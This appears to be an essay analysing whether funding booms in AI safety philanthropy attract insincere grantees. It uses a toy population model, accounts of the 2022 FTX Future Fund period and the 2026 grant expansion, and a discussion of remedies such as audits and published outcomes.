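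Grifters don't have to break the law. *Grant Fraud* (2018), a British guide for charities, defines grant fraud as misusing a grant for something other than its agreed purpose. Its examples include organisations that exist only to steal funding, and fake invoices or bank statements. The researcher in the example could run the agreed experiment, submit genuine receipts and publish a paper that nobody needed, and an auditor would find nothing wrong.

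Many people also fall between the grifter and the believer. A machine-learning researcher may describe ordinary work as "safety" because safety work attracts funding, and half believe it. Another commenter on Kuhn's essay worried less about complete impostors than that, among ten sincere people, the one most inclined to grift might end up with the most influence. A friend had joked that this commenter could change more minds by socialising in Oxford for a few weeks than by writing. Funders may find it hard to distinguish people who are good company from grifters.

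### A model of the grifting share

The model below quantifies Kuhn's steps using invented numbers, so it can show which assumptions matter but not how much grift exists.

grifters next year = grifters now × (1 − detection rate) + newcomers × grifting share of newcomers

sincere people next year = sincere people now × (1 − leaving rate) + newcomers × sincere share of newcomers

The field starts with 100 funded people, five of them grifters. Each year, 40 newcomers join for every 100 people already there, which is close to the recent growth of the AI safety workforce. Weak detection removes 10% of the grifters a year, and strong detection removes 50%. The percentage of sincere people who leave each year is half the percentage of the field who are grifters, so if 10% of the field are grifters, 5% of the sincere people leave.

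In the simpler version, 20% of newcomers are grifters every year. With weak detection, 4.5 of the original five grifters remain after a year and eight more join, for a total of 12.5. About 92.6 of the original 95 sincere people remain and 32 more join, for a total of 124.6. The share of grifters therefore rises from 5% to 9%.

The second version adds Kuhn's claim that grifters help one another. People already in the field choose the newcomers, and each has an equal say. Sincere members still mistakenly choose a grifter one time in five, but grifters choose only other grifters.

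| Year | 20% of newcomers grift, weak detection | 20% of newcomers grift, strong detection | Grifters help choose newcomers, weak detection | Grifters help choose newcomers, strong detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 9% | 8% | 10% | 9% |
| 2 | 12% | 9% | 15% | 12% |
| 3 | 14% | 9% | 20% | 14% |
| 4 | 16% | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| 5 | 17% | 10% | 30% | 16% |

When grifters don't choose newcomers, their share levels off at 20%, the same as among newcomers, even with weak detection. When grifters do choose newcomers, weak detection lets their share rise by about five percentage points a year until almost everyone is a grifter, while strong detection stops it at 20%. Grifters who choose newcomers eventually take over if the detection rate is below 40% a year.

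Kuhn's conclusion therefore depends on grifters gaining control over who joins. The departure of sincere people matters less at first. If none of them ever left, grifters' share in the worst case would be 26% after five years instead of 30%. Entry matters most. If sincere members mistakenly chose grifters 5% of the time instead of 20%, that share would be 10%, lower than strong detection achieves on its own. Slower growth also helps. With ten newcomers a year for every 100 members, a detection rate of 20% would prevent a takeover.

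### Replies to Kuhn

One commenter thought effective altruism's hurdles were high enough to stop grifters, and gave three reasons, each against a different part of the model.

The first was that someone might get an early grant by saying the right words but would need results to get another. That would make detection strong. When another participant asked which AI safety organisations had lost funding because of poor results, people named two and mentioned others that weren't public. But results in this field are unusually hard to judge, because much of the work concerns AI systems that don't exist yet, and a dull paper doesn't show whether its author is a sincere researcher or a grifter.

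The commenter also pointed out that funders turned many applicants down. The FTX Future Fund, the main new funder of 2022, rejected over 95% of applicants to its open call. Other funders were more lenient. Bergal writes in *December 2021*, a report on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, that the fund accepted 54% of applications in the second half of 2021, excluding those it dismissed immediately.

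A high rejection rate doesn't protect a fund if grifters write good applications. If 20% of applicants are grifters, and a fund accepts 6% of sincere applicants and 3% of grifters, then grifters make up 11% of its grantees. If the grifters' applications are more polished and the fund accepts 9% of them, they make up 27%. The fund rejects about 94% of all applicants in both cases.

Lastly, the commenter saw no clear way for a grifter to gain power, because anyone who rose would need good results and so would hardly count as a grifter. This is the most important of the three replies, because the share of grifters in the model levels off if they cannot gain power. It has some support, since Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who now evaluate applications for Lightcone Commons, worked on AI risk for years when it paid little. However, Coefficient Giving has hired some grantmakers straight from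 university, so an ambitious grifter with a good degree could gain power over grants quickly.

### What happened in 2022

The Future Fund launched in February 2022 and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. Fortune (2022) reported that it had awarded $160 million by 1 September. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave roughly $5.5 million a year, would have needed about 29 years to give as much.

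Some of this money was not available to people who merely pretended to worry about AI. The Future Fund gave $10 million to HelixNano, a start-up working on a COVID-19 vaccine, and pledged $7.5 million to the statistics website Our World in Data. HelixNano could ask for money to make a vaccine without professing anyone else's aims.

The best-known warning came that April in "The Vultures Are Circling", a post by someone writing as CitizenTen. CitizenTen knew of 16-year-olds who had received more than the median American salary and 21-year-olds with six- or seven-figure grants. One programme was offering $50,000 scholarships with no conditions. According to the post, people online were boasting that "all I had to do was pretend to care", and had set up chat groups to share ways to game applications.

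Readers objected that the post gave no evidence. CitizenTen agreed that it rested on hearsay and conversations, and had written in the post that the problem "has yet to become an actual problem". Sincere people still far outnumbered insincere ones. People who boast online about easy money may also be exaggerating, and nobody connected any of the quoted boasts to a particular grant.

Kuhn's own evidence was about as thin. Several people had told him of similar remarks, and one person with substantial funding had admitted that their project fitted the donors' priorities poorly, though Kuhn still expected it to do a lot of good. He could recall the community expelling only one group he considered a grifter, a nonprofit called Intentional Insights. That dispute dates from 2016, so the 2022 funding boom can't have caused it. It does support his point about detection, because critics spent a great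 deal of time establishing what such a small organisation had done, and few people will do that for every doubtful grant.

There is better evidence that funders lowered their standards. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund compared its grants from before and after money became scarce at the end of 2022. By the later standard, it would not have made 28% of the earlier 2022 grants. This estimate assumes that its staff scored applications consistently. It is also stronger evidence of waste than of grift, because a project that falls below the later standard may still be sincere. But lower standards also make it easier for insincere applicants to get funded.

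FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, nine months after the Future Fund began, before most grantees had finished their work and before the fund had decided which grants to renew. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* argues that the collapse also ended a debate about money that effective altruists had only just started. A commenter there estimated that the fund had awarded $150–200 million. Some organisations later returned money or repaid it in a settlement because of where it came from, so the repayments are not evidence of how well they had spent it.

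The proven fraud in the 2022 boom was committed by the donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, who is serving 25 years in prison for it. His conviction doesn't settle whether he believed in the causes he funded.

### What is happening in 2026

The main AI safety funders expect to give about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, and donations from Anthropic's staff may add much more. In May, Abraham Rowe wrote in *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (2026) that feelings he remembered from the FTX period were coming back. He recalled that getting money then "basically required that you had a pulse and sounded like an EA". About six months before FTX failed, he had drafted a warning, but he never published it.

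Rowe had since turned down jobs that paid far more than he needed and had no clear benefit. People told him he could have 10 to 1,000 times as much influence if he moved to San Francisco. He kept meeting newcomers who seemed to want introductions to his richer friends, and he knew many people who spent more time trying to influence Anthropic's staff than working out how to do good. But he saw important differences from 2022. Nobody had yet offered him $10,000 to fly to the Bahamas, and he considered Anthropic a legitimate company and did not suspect an enormous fraud.

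Rowe mostly describes temptation among sincere people, himself included. One reader went further and reported a growing number of people and organisations "functionally cosplaying" an interest in effective altruism to get funding, but named none. Another reader thought the talk of easy money came from unusually successful people. This reader estimated that a typical job in the movement attracts 30 to 300 applicants, and that probably thousands of qualified people have never got one. Both readers could be right, since a boom can make money and jobs easy to get for well-connected people while everyone else still struggles.

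Grants to individuals are now much quicker to get. BlueDot decides on rapid grants in about five days and on career transition grants in about 12. Rapid grants now average about $3,200 and career transition grants about $63,000, according to BlueDot's *Grants*. By 1 November, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million, nearly all of them in 2026, according to Manifund. The programme has grown very fast from the 77 rapid grants, worth a little over $50,000 in total, that BlueDot Impact reported in an earlier update.

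A rapid grant is an obvious target for someone who wants easy money. If an insincere application had a one-in-five chance of success, it would earn $640 on average for 15 minutes of writing. BlueDot could check more carefully, but that might cost more than it saved. If 5% of rapid grants went to grifters, a perfect check would save an average of $160 per grant, so it would lose money if it took two hours of work by an employee who costs $100 an hour.

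That calculation leaves out the harm Kuhn was most worried about. According to BlueDot's *Rapid Grants*, successful applicants also join a community and get introductions, event invitations and chances of further funding. A $3,200 grant can therefore lead to a $63,000 one. BlueDot has some protection, because it prefers its own course participants and active members of the community, whom its staff may know. Grantees must also use the money for the agreed purpose and send a short report, which they write themselves, within 60 days of finishing.

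Somewhat larger grants are still hard to get. A second new scheme, grantmaking.ai, offered $1 million in the summer of 2026 and received 581 applications, Manifund reports. The organisers screened out 143, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 (5.7%) received money, about $30,000 each. Scott Alexander's grants programme, which covers many causes besides AI, funded a similar share, 42 of 654 applications (6.4%), according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025).

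Reviewers endorsed 91 projects, nearly three times as many as the scheme could pay for, so small AI safety projects were still competing for money in the middle of a boom. The 143 rejections at the first stage are less informative. Those applicants were not necessarily grifters, since an application can fail because it is off-topic or incomplete.

Brooks, the lead developer of grantmaking.ai, made speed the priority because big funders take months (*We're building grantmaking.ai*, 2026). Applications and reviews were to be mostly public, which lets outsiders spot false claims but also lets pretenders study and copy the winners. Brooks acknowledged that people might game the platform or turn it into a popularity contest, but thought the problem manageable. He hoped to distribute about $1 million a month if the first round went well. By November the organisers had not announced a second round.

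AI has probably made pretending easier since 2022. A pretender once had to learn how people in the field talk, but a chatbot can now imitate them in seconds. Coefficient's programme for founders of new safety organisations automatically rejects submissions that appear to be AI-written. This may catch lazy applicants, but it could also reject sincere ones who use a chatbot to help them write in English.

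### Why so little reported fraud means so little

There appears to be no public proof that any AI safety grantee from either boom stole a grant or invented a project to get one. The 2026 post *Maybe this will sound impolite, but are we now in the vulture-feeding business?* warns that publicity about $37–100 billion of new giving will attract "real scammers", but gives no examples.

In the closest thing to a documented failure, the Future of Life Institute approved a grant to a newspaper's foundation in principle one August, then rejected it in November after further checks. The foundation never received the money. The institute concluded that its vetting had been "insufficient" but that its due diligence had worked. The case shows that an unsuitable applicant could get past the first stage at an established funder, but it isn't evidence of grift.

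We would probably hear of few cases even if grift were fairly common. If each grifter has a 1% chance of being publicly exposed in a given year, a field with 10 grifters has a 90% chance of a year with no exposures, and a field with 100 still has a 37% chance. A year without a scandal therefore raises the odds that there are 10 grifters rather than 100 by a factor of only about two and a half.

The real chance of exposure may well be as low as that. A funder that discovers a bad grant has little reason to publicise the mistake, and an outsider who accuses someone of insincerity has to prove what that person was thinking. Outsiders also often have no detailed grant records to inspect. Manifund notes that the Long-Term Future Fund's last narrative report covers grants up to March 2024. The fund's successor had published no grants by November 2026, though it promised a first report before the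 end of the year. Manifund's database itemises only 9% of the $47 million it attributes to the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

### Evidence that would settle more

Random audits would be the most direct test for fraud. Suppose auditors picked 60 of BlueDot's rapid grants at random, which is less than 5% of the total, and found that every grantee had done roughly what they promised. BlueDot could then be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all its rapid grantees had failed to do so. The auditors would need to speak to people who had seen the work, because a dishonest grantee could fake the paperwork.

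Publishing grant outcomes would help identify waste and some grift. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* follows Alexander's grantees after one year and again after three, and many don't reply. Some may just be busy or embarrassed, but a funder that counted non-replies could at least see whether they had become more common as its budget grew. The Long-Term Future Fund has found it difficult to evaluate its grants. One of its managers wrote that the fund had commissioned evaluations of past grants and was unhappy with the results.

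Renewals are useful evidence only if the second funder looks at the work. If 80% of grantees get more money from people who have read their research, most of them are probably doing something worthwhile. But the same renewal rate could result from one mistake by the first funder if the second trusts its judgment without checking.

The crash of 2022 created a better opportunity to test Kuhn's claim that booms attract people who don't share the field's aims. People who had entered the field only for money had much less reason to stay once FTX failed. A researcher could list the people the Future Fund supported, check how many were still working on the same problems two years later, and compare them with people who had received grants in 2019. The comparison is essential because some sincere people would also have left when they needed an income. If the 2022 group left at a much higher rate,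 that would support Kuhn's claim. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

### Remedies, and what they do to honest disagreement

Low pay used to help screen out people who didn't believe in the work. The Centre for Effective Altruism at first paid its staff £15,000 a year, so anyone who could have earned £40,000 elsewhere was giving up £25,000 a year, and few people would give up that much to fake a belief. Competitive salaries remove this test. They also make the work possible for people with children or debts, and a field that competes with AI companies for engineers can't easily return to low pay.

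Another proposal, from the discussion of *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, is to ask applicants for "proof of novel work", meaning something useful they have done on the problem that others had not. This tests effort rather than enthusiasm, and in the model, lowering the share of grifters among newcomers is especially valuable. The main disadvantage is that applicants need free time to do unpaid work. Funders could pay for that work with a small grant and give a larger one only if the work is good.

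*We Don't Need Better Grant Officers; We Need Better Gates* proposes withholding money until technical monitoring confirms that a laboratory has kept its safety promises. According to one reply, philanthropic grants mostly go to nonprofits and academics, while frontier AI companies pay for their own safety work, so the scheme would not affect the money it was designed to control. Paying an ordinary grant in two instalments would be simpler and would limit the loss from any one grifter, but honest grantees would lose some of the protection that longer grants give.

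Manifund publishes the amount of each regrant and the reason for it. Anyone who knows a grantee can then compare the grant's stated purpose with what the grantee did, at almost no cost to the funder.

A grifter will sound alarmed or reassuring depending on who is paying. In the discussion of unfinished business from 2022, one participant worried less about a student faking an interest to get a free trip than about organisations avoiding annoying donors from AI companies. That priority seems sensible at present, since there is much more evidence of caution towards funders than of outright pretence.

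Testing applicants' opinions would be the worst remedy. CitizenTen warned against it in 2022. A grifter will pass easily by saying whatever the funder wants to hear. The applicant most likely to fail is a sincere researcher who thinks the danger is smaller than the funder believes, or who thinks the funder's favourite AI company should close.
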